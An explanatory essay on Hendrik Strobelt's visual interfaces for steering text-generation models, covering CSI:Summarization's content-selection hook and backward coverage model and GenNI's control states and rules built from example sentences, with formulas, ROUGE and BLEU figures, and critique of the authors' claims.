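# Hendrik Strobelt's interfaces for human-AI collaboration in text generation

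## The argument for designing models around human interaction

Hendrik Strobelt is a computer scientist who builds visual interfaces to machine-learning models. He is a senior research scientist at IBM Research and the explainability lead at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, according to an alumni portrait from TU Dresden (2026), where he first studied. According to a biography from the Swedish research network ELLIIT, he earned his doctorate in visualization at the University of Konstanz and joined IBM in 2017 after postdoctoral work at Harvard and New York University. His main co-authors on text generation are Sebastian Gehrmann and Alexander Rush, who were both in Harvard's natural-language-processing group when the work began.

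Strobelt built CSI:Summarization (2019), for summarizing documents, with Gehrmann, Rush and others, and GenNI (2021), for describing data tables, with Rush and others. Each system lets a person see and change a step inside a model that generates text. Both rest on the claim that people can steer a model only if its designers build that control into the model itself, because a better interface to a finished model can't add it.

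### Generating text one word at a time

Given the opening "The color of the dog is", a neural language model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. "Brown" should get a high probability and "round" a low one. The program picks a word, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the network produces a stop symbol. The example comes from Gehrmann's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Human-AI Collaboration for Natural Language Generation with Interpretable Neural Networks*, which covers much of the joint work with Strobelt. In translation or summarization, the network also takes a source text as input, so a German sentence about a brown dog further raises the probability of "brown".

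Older text-generation programs chose what to say, divided it into sentences, and then put the sentences into words. Neural systems replace these stages with a single function learned from examples. Their output is better, but their intermediate values are long lists of numbers that don't correspond to a readable plan or anything else a user would recognize.

Gehrmann's running example is Anna, a journalist who wants a summary of her own long article. She pastes the article into a 2019 summarizer and gets a summary back. If it dwells on a part she thinks is unimportant, she can fix the text by hand or discard it and write her own. The model can't help her further in either case, because it can't take her corrected version and continue from there. She also can't ask for a different emphasis in plain words, as she could with today's chatbots, because summarizers of that generation accepted only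 a document.

### Why an explanation is not enough

Anna saves time but gives up control over how the summary is produced. In *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference*, Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues (2019) call this a loss of agency, which they set out to solve. The loss is serious for a journalist because she is responsible for the accuracy of what she publishes, and neural models make mistakes that nobody can explain. Gehrmann's dissertation mentions a mistranslation by Facebook's system that led to a wrongful arrest.

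One remedy is for the system to explain its output by showing which parts of the input mattered. Gehrmann thinks explanations help, and clinicians rated the ones he tested highly. But he also noticed that people like explanations that confirm their intuition about how the model works, while explanations that clash with it can leave them confused and less trusting. That is also when they would want to step in. If the summarizer showed Anna every sentence it had drawn on and she disagreed with the selection, she would understand why the summary was bad but still have to rewrite it.

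Gehrmann says that what he calls a "team member" model must be interpretable and controllable. Interpretable means that a person can follow the steps that lead to an output. Controllable means that a person who disagrees with a step can change it, and the output changes to match.

An interface can give Anna control over which content matters only if the model selects that content in a step a person can read. An interface designer who receives a finished model can display little more than its inputs, outputs and internal numbers. Model designers therefore have to consider the interactions before they fix the model's structure, and interface designers have to know which kinds of structure can be trained. Gehrmann and colleagues call their framework for this joint work collaborative semantic inference, or CSI. "Semantic" refers to the user acting on things that carry meaning for them, such as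 sentences, and "inference" is the field's word for running a trained model.

The core of this argument predates deep learning. In her 1994 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Barbara Grosz, who later co-supervised Gehrmann's dissertation, argued that designers have to plan for collaboration from the start because, as she wrote in the published version, *Collaborative Systems (AAAI-94 Presidential Address)* (1996), it "cannot be patched on". At the time, user interface researchers were split between building agents that automate tasks and building tools that people manipulate directly. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed combining the two, and one of his principles is to provide ways for the user and agent to refine a result together.

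Automated methods may be biased and may erode people's expertise, but in *Agency + Automation* the visualization researcher Jeffrey Heer also lists drawbacks of user control: people express their intentions ambiguously, bring biases of their own, and can't keep up at scale. He proposes a shared representation of the task that both the person and the program can act on. Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues add a way to put such a representation inside a neural network. The National Science Foundation funded a Harvard project that followed the same plan and was to include quantitative and qualitative user studies. The 2019 paper supports the plan with a prototype, a worked scenario and some internal tests, which show that the design is feasible but not how much it helps.

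### From watching a model to steering it

Strobelt and his co-authors distinguish three roles. Architects design new kinds of model. Trainers apply an existing kind to data from a field they know well. End-users, like Anna or a clinician reading a risk score, work with a trained model and may not know how it works. CSI is mainly meant to let end-users steer the model, so its controls must make sense to people who don't know what a neural network is.

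The authors also sort existing tools by how tightly the interface connects to the model:

- **Passive observation** presents fixed information. TensorBoard, a widely used dashboard, plots how well a model is doing as it trains.
- **Interactive observation** lets the user change something and watch the effect. Seq2Seq-Vis, an earlier tool by Strobelt, Gehrmann and others, works this way on translation. Faced with a bad translation, a trainer can alter the source sentence or restrict the model's choices until it's clear which component caused the error.
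- **Interactive collaboration** makes the user's intervention part of how the output comes about. The authors' example is GANPaint, an image editor that Strobelt built with David Bau and others.

GANPaint uses a network that generates pictures of imaginary scenes. Some units in the network correspond to trees, others to doors or domes. When the user brushes "tree" over part of a picture, the program activates the tree units for that area, and the network redraws the scene with a tree it generates. *Human interaction and collaboration with ML models*, a set of talk slides by Strobelt, presents GANPaint as its main example of human-AI collaboration. He concludes that such tools help people build intuition about a model as well as make things with it.

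GANPaint also fits the argument awkwardly. Bau, Strobelt and colleagues found the tree units, which nobody had deliberately designed, by dissecting a network that had already been trained. A usable control can therefore sometimes be found after training, so "it cannot be patched on" is too strong as a general law. The argument still supports a weaker but substantial claim. Someone has to work inside the model, and designing the control in advance lets a team choose the concept users need instead of being limited to those the network happened to keep separate.

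Collaboration in this sense can shape a model or a single decision. Users shape the model by labeling or correcting examples. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, which may change any later output. Shaping a decision leaves the parameters unchanged, so if Anna tells the summarizer to ignore a paragraph, only that summary changes. When Gehrmann and colleagues surveyed the field in 2019, they found several tools for shaping models but only one, GANPaint, for shaping decisions. They wanted CSI to fill this gap.

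### Latent variables and hooks

The approach relies on a latent variable, a quantity that a probabilistic model must infer because the data does not include it. For instance, a collection of articles and their summaries does not record which words each writer judged important, but an architect can add a variable for that judgment. The authors call the variable a hook if it means something to users and the interface lets them read and set it.

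They illustrate the argument with a railway junction. A model correctly predicts where a train will end up, but two tracks lead there and the prediction doesn't show which one the train will take. If the model has a lever, anyone can tell the route from the lever's position. Better still, as Gehrmann's dissertation stresses, a person can move the lever to send the train down the right-hand track.

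In symbols, write z for the hook. The model's prediction then splits into two parts:

p(next word | text so far, source) = Σ_z p(next word | text so far, source, z) × p(z | text so far, source)

A "hook network" estimates p(z | text so far, source), the probability of each value of the hook. A "prediction network" estimates the other factor, the probability of the next word given the hook's value. The sum runs over all values of z.

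The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she", so an English translation has to add a gender that the Turkish sentence lacks. Google Translate began to show both versions and let the user pick. Gehrmann and colleagues treat gender here as a hook. Suppose that, for a sentence about a doctor, the hook network gives "masculine" a probability of 0.8 and "feminine" 0.2. A system that always takes the likeliest word will print "he", and the user never learns that there was a choice. If the user sets the hook to "feminine", the probabilities become 0 and 1, and the prediction network continues with "she". In Google's version, which Gehrmann and colleagues call only "semi-collaborative", the user chooses once between finished sentences, with no further interaction.

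Forward inference runs the model from the input, through the hook, to the output text. Backward inference starts from a complete text and estimates which hook values would account for it, written p(z | whole text, source). This is trivial for "She is a doctor" but more useful when the hook covers every word of a long article, because the text being explained can be one that a person wrote. In the summarization prototype, Anna could type her own sentence and see which passages it appears to cover. With only forward inference, she could direct the model but couldn't bring her own writing into the exchange.

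A hook exposes one decision, but the prediction network behind it remains as opaque as before. Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledge that CSI doesn't solve the problem of biased data or the problem of interpreting neural networks in general.

### When the extra work pays

Strobelt and his co-authors limit CSI to tasks in which a person and a model produce something together. This excludes face recognition that unlocks a phone, because it has no shared output. Someone must also have time to look at each case, which excludes processing data in bulk.

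Adding hooks also has drawbacks. Each additional latent variable makes training harder, may make the model worse at its task, and gives the user another thing to attend to. Gehrmann and colleagues leave open how many hooks are useful, and their prototype has only one. A control that users would love may also be too demanding for the model. Their example is a poetry assistant that has to suggest rhyming lines even for verses a person has written, which might constrain the model so much that it breaks.

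They argue that the investment can still be worthwhile, since a team can reuse its techniques across projects and companies use many applications for years. This is the weakest part of the argument because it relies on experience with one prototype, gives no cost figures, and assumes that the model will be used as long as the application. A team that switches to a different kind of model may have to rebuild its hook.

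Even when people control a model, working from its suggestions may pull them toward whatever it has learned. Gehrmann cites research on predictive keyboards that changed the sentiment of what people wrote. Anna could likewise control every step and still end up with a gloomier summary than she intended. Gehrmann and his coauthors therefore say that measuring speed and accuracy won't be enough to evaluate such systems.

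### Whether "collaboration" is the right word

In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, Advait Sarkar (2023) argues that researchers should drop the phrase because AI is a tool, and nobody speaks of carpenter-hammer collaboration. He says a system would have to behave like a human collaborator in all important respects to count as one, and he thought that almost certainly no system did in 2023. His deeper objection is that calling AI a partner hides the people who wrote or labeled its training data, often for little pay, and whose skill it replays. Sarkar describes apparent human-AI collaboration as "human-human collaboration, distanced and disguised". He accepts that the phrase is well meant, as a reply to stories in which machines replace people.

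The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman agrees with him on the first point. Shneiderman prefers the term "supertool" and worries that talk of teammates leads designers to imitate human abilities instead of using what computers do differently. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) quotes this view in its review of the dispute. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), another review, associates the tool view with control, predictable results and clear responsibility.

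Gehrmann and colleagues define collaboration by the user's ability to give feedback that shapes the model or its decisions while both work on the same output. This definition doesn't require the model to have goals or a mind, but it does exclude simple tools such as hammers, which can't propose a draft. The design argument for collaborative semantic inference (CSI) doesn't depend on the word "collaboration", and would still hold if CSI were called a method for building better tools.

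However, the definition is too broad to justify the terms "team member" and "intelligent partner", which Gehrmann also uses. A thermostat fits it, since it displays its setting and acts on corrections, but nobody considers a thermostat a team member. Gehrmann wants artificial partners to know their limitations and ask clarifying questions, and a hook provides neither ability.

The authors have no answer to Sarkar's point about labor, because their definition covers only the person at the screen. The summarizers in Gehrmann's dissertation were trained on bullet points from news websites and *New York Times* summaries written by library scientists. A hook can show Anna which sentences of her article a summary draws on, but it gives her no information about the people whose summaries were used to train the model. Part of Sarkar's case against the collaborator label has weakened since 2023, because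 it relied on language models learning from text alone, which has changed, as he expected. His point about the hidden workers doesn't depend on how capable the models become.

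## How CSI:Summarization lets a user choose what a summary covers

CSI:Summarization has one hook, which controls the words the model may copy from an article into its summary. Anna sets the hook by selecting and deselecting sentences in the article. A second model estimates which parts of the article her draft covers.

### A worked example of a hook

With the source and the text so far left out, the hook formula shortens to:

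p(next word) = Σ_z p(next word | z) × p(z)

Take an invented case in which an article has a passage about an ocean. Let z = 1 mean that the summary covers this passage and z = 0 that it doesn't. The hook network puts p(z = 1) at 0.3. The prediction network gives the word "ocean" a probability of 0.5 if z = 1 and 0.02 if z = 0, so:

p("ocean") = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.164

The case z = 1 contributes 0.15 of that 0.164. If "ocean" appears in the summary, the probability that z was 1 therefore rises from 0.3 to 0.15 / 0.164, or about 0.91. Estimating z from the output in this way is backward inference.

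If Anna wants to omit the passage, she sets p(z = 1) to 0. The probability of "ocean" then falls to 0.02 rather than 0, because the prediction network sometimes produces the word even when z = 0. This leftover probability limits how much a hook controls the output, and the user can't set it.

### Attention and copying

*Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) presents the kind of summarizer that CSI:Summarization extends. The summarizer is a neural network in which an encoder turns each word of the article into a vector, a list of numbers, and a decoder writes the summary. Before each new word, the network gives the article's words attention weights that add up to 1, and the decoder draws mainly on the words with the highest weights. In the paper's example, after writing "Germany", the network can attend to "victorious" and "win" in the article and produce "beat".

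A network that only generates words can't go beyond its fixed vocabulary. When See and colleagues gave such a network an article about Muhammadu Buhari, who had just won Nigeria's presidency, it printed placeholders for unknown words instead of his name. They therefore let the network copy words from the article as well. At each step it computes p_gen, the weight it gives to generating a word from its vocabulary of 50,000, and the rest of the weight goes to copying:

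p(w) = p_gen × p_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × (total attention on w in the article)

A common word that also occurs in the article can get probability from both terms.

The choice between generating and copying is already a latent variable, since the training summaries don't record it. But it would make a poor hook, because it changes with every word of the summary and a journalist has no reason to care whether "ocean" comes from the vocabulary or from the article. The model has no variable for which parts of the article get into the summary, which is what Anna cares about.

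### A tag for every source word

Gehrmann, Deng and Rush added such a variable in *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization* (2018). They had noticed that summarizers that copy words from the article tend to copy long stretches of it. In their baseline, more than half of the copied words were in runs of over ten words, compared with 10% in summaries written by people. Earlier research had also found that people first select the important phrases and then paraphrase them.

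Their "content selector" is a separate network that estimates a tag of 1 or 0 for each word of the article. The summarizer may copy a word only if its tag is 1. No dataset came with such tags, so they matched each training article to its human-written summary and assigned a 1 to words in the longest sequences that the two texts shared. The tags therefore identify words that the summary's writer reused, which is only a rough stand-in for importance. If the writer covered a passage entirely in new words, its tags are 0.

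For a new article, the selector computes the probability that each word's tag is 1. The program sets the copying weight to zero for every word whose probability is below a threshold of 0.1 to 0.2 and rescales the remaining weights. In the paper's example, the ordinary summarizer copies a whole sentence about Angela Merkel's Easter trip, including her husband's name and his job as a chemistry professor. With the tags, it leaves out both details.

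The program uses this one set of tags and does not sum over z. Each tag has two possible values, so a 400-word article, the maximum length used in training, would have 2^400 combinations to sum over.

Gehrmann's dissertation gives these 2018 scores for the same type of summarizer with and without content selection:

| Test articles | Content selection | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
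| CNN and *Daily Mail* | No | 39.12 | 17.35 | 36.12 |
| CNN and *Daily Mail* | Yes | 41.22 | 18.68 | 38.34 |
| *New York Times* | No | 45.13 | 30.13 | 39.67 |
| *New York Times* | Yes | 47.38 | 31.23 | 41.81 |

ROUGE measures how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person, on a scale from 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both summaries. Content selection raised every score, so this hook improved the model, although its designers had feared that hooks might make it worse.

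The gain is modest in absolute terms. Taking the first three sentences of each CNN or *Daily Mail* article gets ROUGE scores of 40.1, 17.5 and 36.3, which beats the summarizer without content selection and comes close to the one with it. ROUGE doesn't measure whether a summary is true. The selector set all the tags in these tests, so the scores don't show how good the summaries are when a person sets the tags.

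The selector also needed little training data. Gehrmann and colleagues took a summarizer trained on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles and applied it to the *New York Times*, where it scored 25.63 on ROUGE-1. Adding a selector trained on only 1,000 *New York Times* sentences raised the score to 30.62. This supports the argument that hooks can be worth the effort, at least when they are as simple as this one.

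It gives less support to the argument for co-design. Three attempts to build content selection into the summarizer's training all scored below the ordinary summarizer on ROUGE-1. The version that worked used a summarizer trained without tags and restricted its copying afterwards. So the hook in CSI's main demonstration, like the one in GANPaint, was added to a model that had already been trained.

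### How Anna's selection changes the tags

Anna's selection sets a prior on the tags, a probability that the program combines with the selector's estimate. When she deselects a sentence, the prior for a tag of 1 drops to zero for every word in it. The combined probability is then zero whatever the selector estimates, so the summarizer can't copy those words from that sentence.

Selecting a sentence has a weaker effect than deselecting one because it only lets the model copy from it. The selector may still rate the sentence's words as unimportant. To get a summary sentence about a particular passage, Anna has to narrow the selection until the model has little else to copy from.

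### Estimating what a draft covers

Anna also needs to know which parts of the article her draft already covers, counting any sentences she wrote herself. In the toy case, the backward probability came from the same numbers that produced the word. For CSI:Summarization, Gehrmann and colleagues instead built a separate backward model that takes the article and any summary and scores each word of the article.

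The model represents every word in both texts as a vector that reflects the word's context. Call the vector for the i-th article word x_i and the vector for the k-th summary word y_k. For each article word, the model gives every one of the m summary words an attention weight a_k, multiplies the vectors by their weights, and adds them up:

c_i = Σ_{k=1}^{m} a_k × y_k

The result, c_i, represents the part of the summary that matters most for that article word. A small network then takes both vectors and computes the probability that the summary used the word:

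p(t_i = 1 | x, y) = σ(W₂ tanh(W₁[x_i, c_i] + b₁) + b₂)

Here t_i is the word's tag, x is the whole article, y is the whole summary, and [x_i, c_i] is the two vectors joined end to end. The model learns W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ in training. Tanh lets the model capture relationships that a weighted sum would miss, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The interface underlines in red the words that the model tags as covered.

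### Anna and the water on Mars

The 2019 paper demonstrates the interface with a scenario in which a user, Anna, summarizes a CNN article about water on Mars. The article is on the left of the screen and the summary is on the right. Blue highlights show what Anna has selected, and gray ribbons between summary sentences and article sentences show attention. Each sentence has a small box in the middle of the screen, so she can keep track of sentences that don't fit in the window. A box gets a red border when, according to the backward model, the summary covers its sentence.

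Anna selects the whole article and requests three sentences. The ribbons show that one long passage, about Mars's early water reservoirs and oceans, has become two summary sentences. She likes the focus but wants more detail, so she clicks "match", which limits her selection to the text underlined in red, and requests another sentence. The suggestion is about how Mars lost its water over billions of years. She deletes it, uses the backward model's result to find the article sentence it was based on, deselects that sentence and tries again. She keeps the next suggestion, about heavy water in the polar ice caps.

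Next she types "the water is" and an ellipsis, and the model finishes the sentence. She changes "is" to "was", and the red underlines update. Then she notices that the summary doesn't cover a sentence about the depth of the Martian ocean. She selects that sentence, requests a summary sentence, and cuts a repeated "nasa scientists say" from the result. Finally, she looks over the red borders and decides that her six sentences cover the article well enough.

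The program generates text only on request, because new text could change the draft in ways that confuse the user. It runs the backward model automatically after each edit, since that can't overwrite anything.

The suggestions stay very close to the article. The sentence about water loss that Anna rejects is identical to one in the article, and the one about heavy water is missing only a few words at each end. The model typically copies this closely. In the 2018 tests with content selection, only 0.5% of the words in its summaries didn't occur in the source article, compared with 14.8% for summaries written by people. Because the model mostly picks sentences and trims them, choosing sentences is a natural way to control it.

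The sentence that Anna begins herself turns out worse. In a NASA press release, the scientist Michael Mumma says that "the planet was very likely wet" for longer than people had thought. The model adds the end of this quotation to Anna's opening, producing "the water is very likely wet". Anna corrects only the tense, so the sentence still makes no sense, but Gehrmann and colleagues describe it as acceptable to her. The red underlines can't catch such mistakes because they show an estimate of which content a summary uses, not whether it uses that content correctly.

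The coverage check is also lenient, since a box gets its red border as soon as one word of the sentence counts as covered. The 2019 paper concludes that Anna's sentences summarize the article "pretty well". Gehrmann words this more carefully in his dissertation, where Anna judges the summary appropriate "by this metric".

### What the team changed along the way

The first backward model was accurate by the team's measurements, but it didn't reveal anything useful in the interface. The team then trained a different model that performed much better and produced results that matched people's intuition.

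At first, the display had separate views for the selection behind the latest suggestion, the backward model's result, and the selection for the next request, plus a combined view that showed where they overlapped. In internal tests, people found only the combined view useful because it saved them from switching back and forth, so the team put the blue and red markings on the same text.

Early versions of CSI:Summarization did not limit the number of sentences, and the summaries were often repetitive or ungrammatical. The model architects on the team pointed out that the training data contained few summaries longer than three sentences. Users also had more control over the content when they started with a short summary and built it up. The prototype therefore begins with a few sentences and then adds one at a time.

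These changes are better evidence for co-design than Anna's scenario, which the designers wrote themselves. The training data made long summaries bad, but someone who worked only on the interface would have seen the bad summaries without knowing the cause. The backward model had good accuracy, so someone who worked only on the model would have left it alone.

### Does the interface show the model's reasoning?

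Gehrmann and colleagues say that CSI exposes a model's intermediate reasoning. This is partly right for the tags, which are a real step in producing the summary. Changing them changes which words the summarizer can copy. The gray ribbons are also informative when the model copies, because a high copying weight on a word means that the model is copying it.

The red underlines are different. They estimate what a summary covers, not how the summarizer produced it, because the backward model is independent of the summarizer and takes only the two finished texts as input. If Anna typed the same sentence the summarizer would have written, the underlines would be the same. The paper blurs this distinction when Anna uses the backward model to find the article sentence with "the highest influence" on a suggestion. The mistake does little harm when suggestions are nearly verbatim, because anyone can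 see where the text came from. It would matter more for a summarizer that paraphrased freely or made things up.

The team was satisfied with the second backward model when it matched human intuition about where a sentence came from. That test is reasonable for a tool that estimates coverage, but it doesn't show how the network produced the sentence. A person's intuition about that can be wrong, and a model that matches it will be wrong in the same way.

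As in the toy example, the tags block copying but not generation. The encoder still reads the whole article, including the sentences Anna has deselected, and the summarizer can still generate any word in its vocabulary. Gehrmann and colleagues saw this happen "quite frequently" in 2018. When the tags interrupted a copied phrase, the summarizer sometimes switched to a different word and sometimes generated the blocked one anyway. If the same fact appears in another sentence that Anna has left selected, the model can also copy it from there.

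In *To Point or Not to Point*, Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied See's original summarizer, which has no tags. On CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, its average p_gen was 0.204, so copying, the route Anna's control acts on, had about four times the weight of generating. But even when p_gen was high, the model often generated the next word of the phrase it was copying, so generation can continue a passage from the article almost as copying would.

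Wilber and colleagues also forced the summarizer to generate more by setting a minimum for p_gen. They gave it an article about the soccer player Raheem Sterling, who had scored six goals that season. With a minimum of 0.75, one sentence of the summary had the right number and the next had three. With a minimum of 1, which rules out copying, the summary began with an invented match between two Manchester teams. Deselecting a few sentences restricts the model much less, because it can still copy from the rest of the article. But a very narrow selection could lead to the same kind of error.

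If Anna has to keep a claim out of her summary, for example because a source has withdrawn it, she would be safer deleting the sentence from the article before she pastes it in. The summarizer would lose some context. Gehrmann and colleagues found that summaries got drastically worse when they trained summarizers on only the words the selector had picked, but that method removed words throughout the article. Cutting one sentence should do much less damage. She would still have to read the summary, since the claim might appear elsewhere in the article or the model might make up something similar.

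## How GenNI turns examples into rules for generated text

A chatbot that describes restaurants sends its sentences to users without anyone checking them first, so its builder needs a way to control what it writes. *GenNI* (Strobelt, Kinley and colleagues, 2021) presents the Generation Negotiation Interface for this situation. The builder turns a few example sentences into a rule, which then applies to every restaurant in the database.

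### Why accurate text isn't enough

GenNI's main test case is the E2E dataset, about 50,000 restaurant descriptions that crowd workers wrote from short tables. Each table has up to eight fields: name, type of establishment, food, price range, customer rating, area, a nearby landmark, and whether the place is family-friendly.

Templates such as "NAME is a FOOD TYPE" give a programmer precise control, but someone has to write a version for every way a table can be incomplete. Their output isn't always worse than neural text. When Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019) compared systems from 17 institutions in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, some hand-built systems beat some neural ones on overall quality and variety.

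Neural systems need no templates, but they leave out, invent or change facts. In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) found that a plain neural model left out 15.8% of the facts in the tables of restaurant data and added or changed fewer than 0.2%. Many of these errors came from the training data, where up to 40% of the descriptions omit or add something. Training the same model on automatically cleaned data cut its total error rate from 15.9% to 1.0%, but it didn't give anyone control over the text.

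Current models make few such errors even without special training. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on turning small sets of facts into sentences. An automated judge found that fewer than 1% of the large models' outputs contained made-up information and fewer than 1% left out facts.

The scenario that Strobelt and colleagues use to explain GenNI gives a better reason for it. Alice, who is building a chatbot, wants descriptions that mention only the food and the type of establishment. For one row, the model writes "the phoenix is a french pub near cafe sicilia in the city centre ." Every fact is correct, but she didn't want the location.

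### A state for every word

GenNI's hook is the control state, a label that the interface shows as a color or a letter. Write x for the table, y for the words and z for their states. The model picks a state, then a word, and repeats:

z₁ ~ p(z₁ | x), then y₁ ~ p(y₁ | x, z₁)

z₂ ~ p(z₂ | x, z₁, y₁), then y₂ ~ p(y₂ | x, z₁, y₁, z₂)

The sign ~ means "drawn from". (The paper's first line gives the probability of the first word as p(z₁ | x, z₁), which is a misprint.) Each choice depends on the table and all earlier choices. Multiplying the probabilities gives p(y, z | x), the probability of the whole sentence and its states.

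In Alice's example, the model uses state F for the restaurant's name, J for "is", K for "a", E for the food, C for the type of establishment and T for the period, which counts as a word. A state limits the choice of words but doesn't fully determine it. C, for example, can produce "restaurant", "coffee shop" or "pub".

### How the states get their meanings

The training data contains tables and sentences but no states, so a second network, the inference network, estimates the states from a table and a finished sentence. It uses a linear-chain conditional random field, which scores how well each state suits each word and how well it follows the previous state. Because only neighboring states interact, a program can work through the sentence word by word and compare just 26 × 26 pairs of states at each step. Checking every possible sequence would take too long, since a seven-word sentence with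 26 possible states per word has 26⁷, or about 8 billion, sequences.

The two networks train together. The inference network, q, proposes states for a training sentence, and the generator, p, learns to predict those states and the words. Training adjusts both networks to raise this quantity:

E_q[log p(y, z | x)] + H(q)

The first term is the average log probability that the generator gives to the sentence and its proposed states, so it rises when the states help to predict the words. The second term is the entropy of q, which is higher when the inference network spreads its probability over several state sequences, so it discourages the network from concentrating it on one too early.

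A slight change to the inference network usually doesn't change which letter it picks, so it gives training no signal. Fu, Tan and colleagues solved this in *Latent Template Induction with Gumbel-CRFs* (2020) by adding random noise to the scores and replacing the pick with a weighted blend of letters. A slight change to the network then alters the blend, which gives training a signal at every word. GenNI uses their method, which took about a third as long per batch of examples as a common alternative that gives one signal for the whole sequence.

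None of this guarantees that people can interpret a state. In the model that Fu and colleagues trained, one state always marked the restaurant's name, but one pair of states covered both "is located" and "is a family friendly". Strobelt and his co-authors therefore use a technique from Li and Rush's *Posterior Control of Blackbox Generation* (2020) to make the states more likely to match table fields.

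A program looks for places where a training sentence repeats a table entry exactly. If the landmark is "Clare Hall" and those words appear in the sentence, they should get the landmark's state. Li and Rush subtract a penalty from the training score when the inference network gives those words another state, gives the landmark's state to other words, or doesn't use that state exactly once. The network can still use another state if the better fit outweighs the penalty.

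This soft penalty worked better than forcing the match. On the restaurant validation data, the model's BLEU score was 72.9 with the penalty, 69.4 with forced matches and 69.1 with neither. BLEU measures how many of a text's sequences of one to four words also occur in human-written versions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Exact matching misses paraphrases, such as "cheap" for a price under 10 dollars. It also doesn't work for family-friendliness, because the table lists this attribute only as "yes" or "no".

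GenNI follows the argument for co-design more closely than CSI:Summarization does. GenNI's generator learns to use its states during training, whereas CSI:Summarization's tags restricted an already trained model.

### Three ways to run the model

In free generation, the model searches for the most probable combination of words and states for a table. It can't try every combination, so it uses beam search. For example, it might keep the five best three-word openings, extend each by a state and a word, keep the five best four-word openings, and so on. This can miss the best sentence if its opening looks unlikely. GenNI shows the openings as a tree, where the user can click on a word and try an alternative.

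In controlled generation, the user also supplies a constraint graph, a diagram of the permitted sequences of states. A regular expression, a compact notation for patterns, can express the same constraint. In A.B*, the first word must have state A, the second can have any state, and any further words must have state B. At each step, beam search drops the partial texts that the graph doesn't allow.

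In the third mode, inferred control, the user writes a sentence for a table, and GenNI runs backward inference on that sentence. People can therefore begin a rule with an ordinary sentence, without knowing what any of the letters mean.

### From two examples to a rule

Alice types the description she wants for the first row, "the phoenix is a french pub ." The inference network returns FFJKECT, with one F for each word of the name. She makes this sequence her rule and requests a forecast, which applies the rule to other randomly chosen rows and shows the results beside their tables.

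One row describes a pub called Strada and has no food type. The rule requires two words for the name and one for the food, so the model prints "strada" twice and makes up a food type.

Alice corrects the sentence to "strada is a pub .", which gives FJKCT. Merging the two sequences produces this rule, in which the vertical bar means "or":

F(FJKE|JK)CT

Alternatively, she can edit the first rule by hand so that F can repeat and E is optional. In the usual notation, with + for "one or more" and ? for "optional", that is:

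F+JKE?CT

Strobelt and his co-authors offer both methods without comparing them. The comparison below is not in their paper but follows from the two patterns:

| Restaurant | States needed | Merged rule | Hand-edited rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-word name, food known | FFJKECT | Accepts | Accepts |
| One-word name, no food type | FJKCT | Accepts | Accepts |
| One-word name, food known | FJKECT | Rejects | Accepts |
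| Two-word name, no food type | FFJKCT | Rejects | Accepts |
| Three-word name, food known | FFFJKECT | Rejects | Accepts |

The merged rule allows only the two sequences that Alice supplied. For a restaurant with a one-word name and a known food type, the model has to omit the food type or add a second word to the name. If it omits the food type, the forecast will look fine unless Alice compares the sentence with the table.

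The hand-edited rule covers all five cases but constrains the model less. It still permits "strada strada is a pub", and it also lets the model leave out a food type that the table contains. In the paper's scenario, the model happens to get Strada right under this rule. Neither rule can refer to the table, so Alice can't tell GenNI to mention a food type only if the table lists one.

Alice can refine the rule and forecast its effects as many times as she likes, then export the rule for use with the model. Early versions of GenNI had all their views in a single column. The team later put the rule on the left and the forecasts on the right, after realizing that people go back and forth between them.

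### Dates and restaurants

A model architect ran both of the paper's use cases. GenNI is also intended for "technical editors", who know the task but not the model. The paper reports no trial with them.

The first use case was a small model trained on artificial data. Each table contained a day, a month and a year, and each sentence gave the date in one of eight formats, such as "today is the fourteenth of september, 2015 ." The task was simple enough to check whether the states made sense, and they did. There were separate states for the year, the month, days written as ordinals and days written as plain numbers.

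The architect then typed "the date is september the fourteenth, 2015 ." and used its states as a rule. Some ordinals take two words, like "twenty first", so the architect let the ordinal's state repeat.

In early testing, this process also helped the architect find an error in the model's implementation. Strobelt and colleagues mention this only as an anecdote and don't say what the error was. It is still the most concrete benefit in the paper, though it is one for model builders.

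In the second use case, every restaurant description had to mention the location and whether the place was family-friendly. The architect used GenNI's overview of the table fields and words that go with each state to learn that state A stood for the area and state G for the landmark. The resulting rule let a description begin freely and then required both states, in either order. The forecasts contained full locations such as "near raja indian cuisine in the city centre", but one of them didn't mention families.

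To find the missing states, the architect typed "it is family friendly ." and "it is not family friendly ." The two sentences got the same states except for an extra one for "not", so merging the two sequences made that state optional. The architect then generated descriptions for tables with "yes" or "no" in the family-friendly field. The descriptions were right for both values, and the model sometimes wrote "kid friendly", which the architect had never typed, whereas a template would have repeated its author's wording.

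### The effect on text quality

Strobelt and his co-authors write in their abstract that the use cases "improve over uncontrolled generation approaches". However, they report no scores or error counts to support this. The closest evidence comes from the two papers whose methods they combined, which give these BLEU scores on the restaurant test data:

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Rule-based templates | 43.8 |
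| Neural model with control states, not linked to table fields | 65.8 |
| Standard neural baseline | 65.9 |
| Li and Rush's neural model without control states | 66.3 |
| Li and Rush's neural model with control states linked to table fields | 67.1 |
| Best neural model in the comparison, without control states | 74.7 |

Li and Rush conclude that control states don't reduce quality, and their two models support this because both come from the same system. Fu and colleagues, who trained the model with unlinked states, conclude that template-like control involves some loss of quality because the best uncontrolled model performs much better. These conclusions are compatible, since adding states to a given model seems harmless, but a team that requires states may have to give up a better model.

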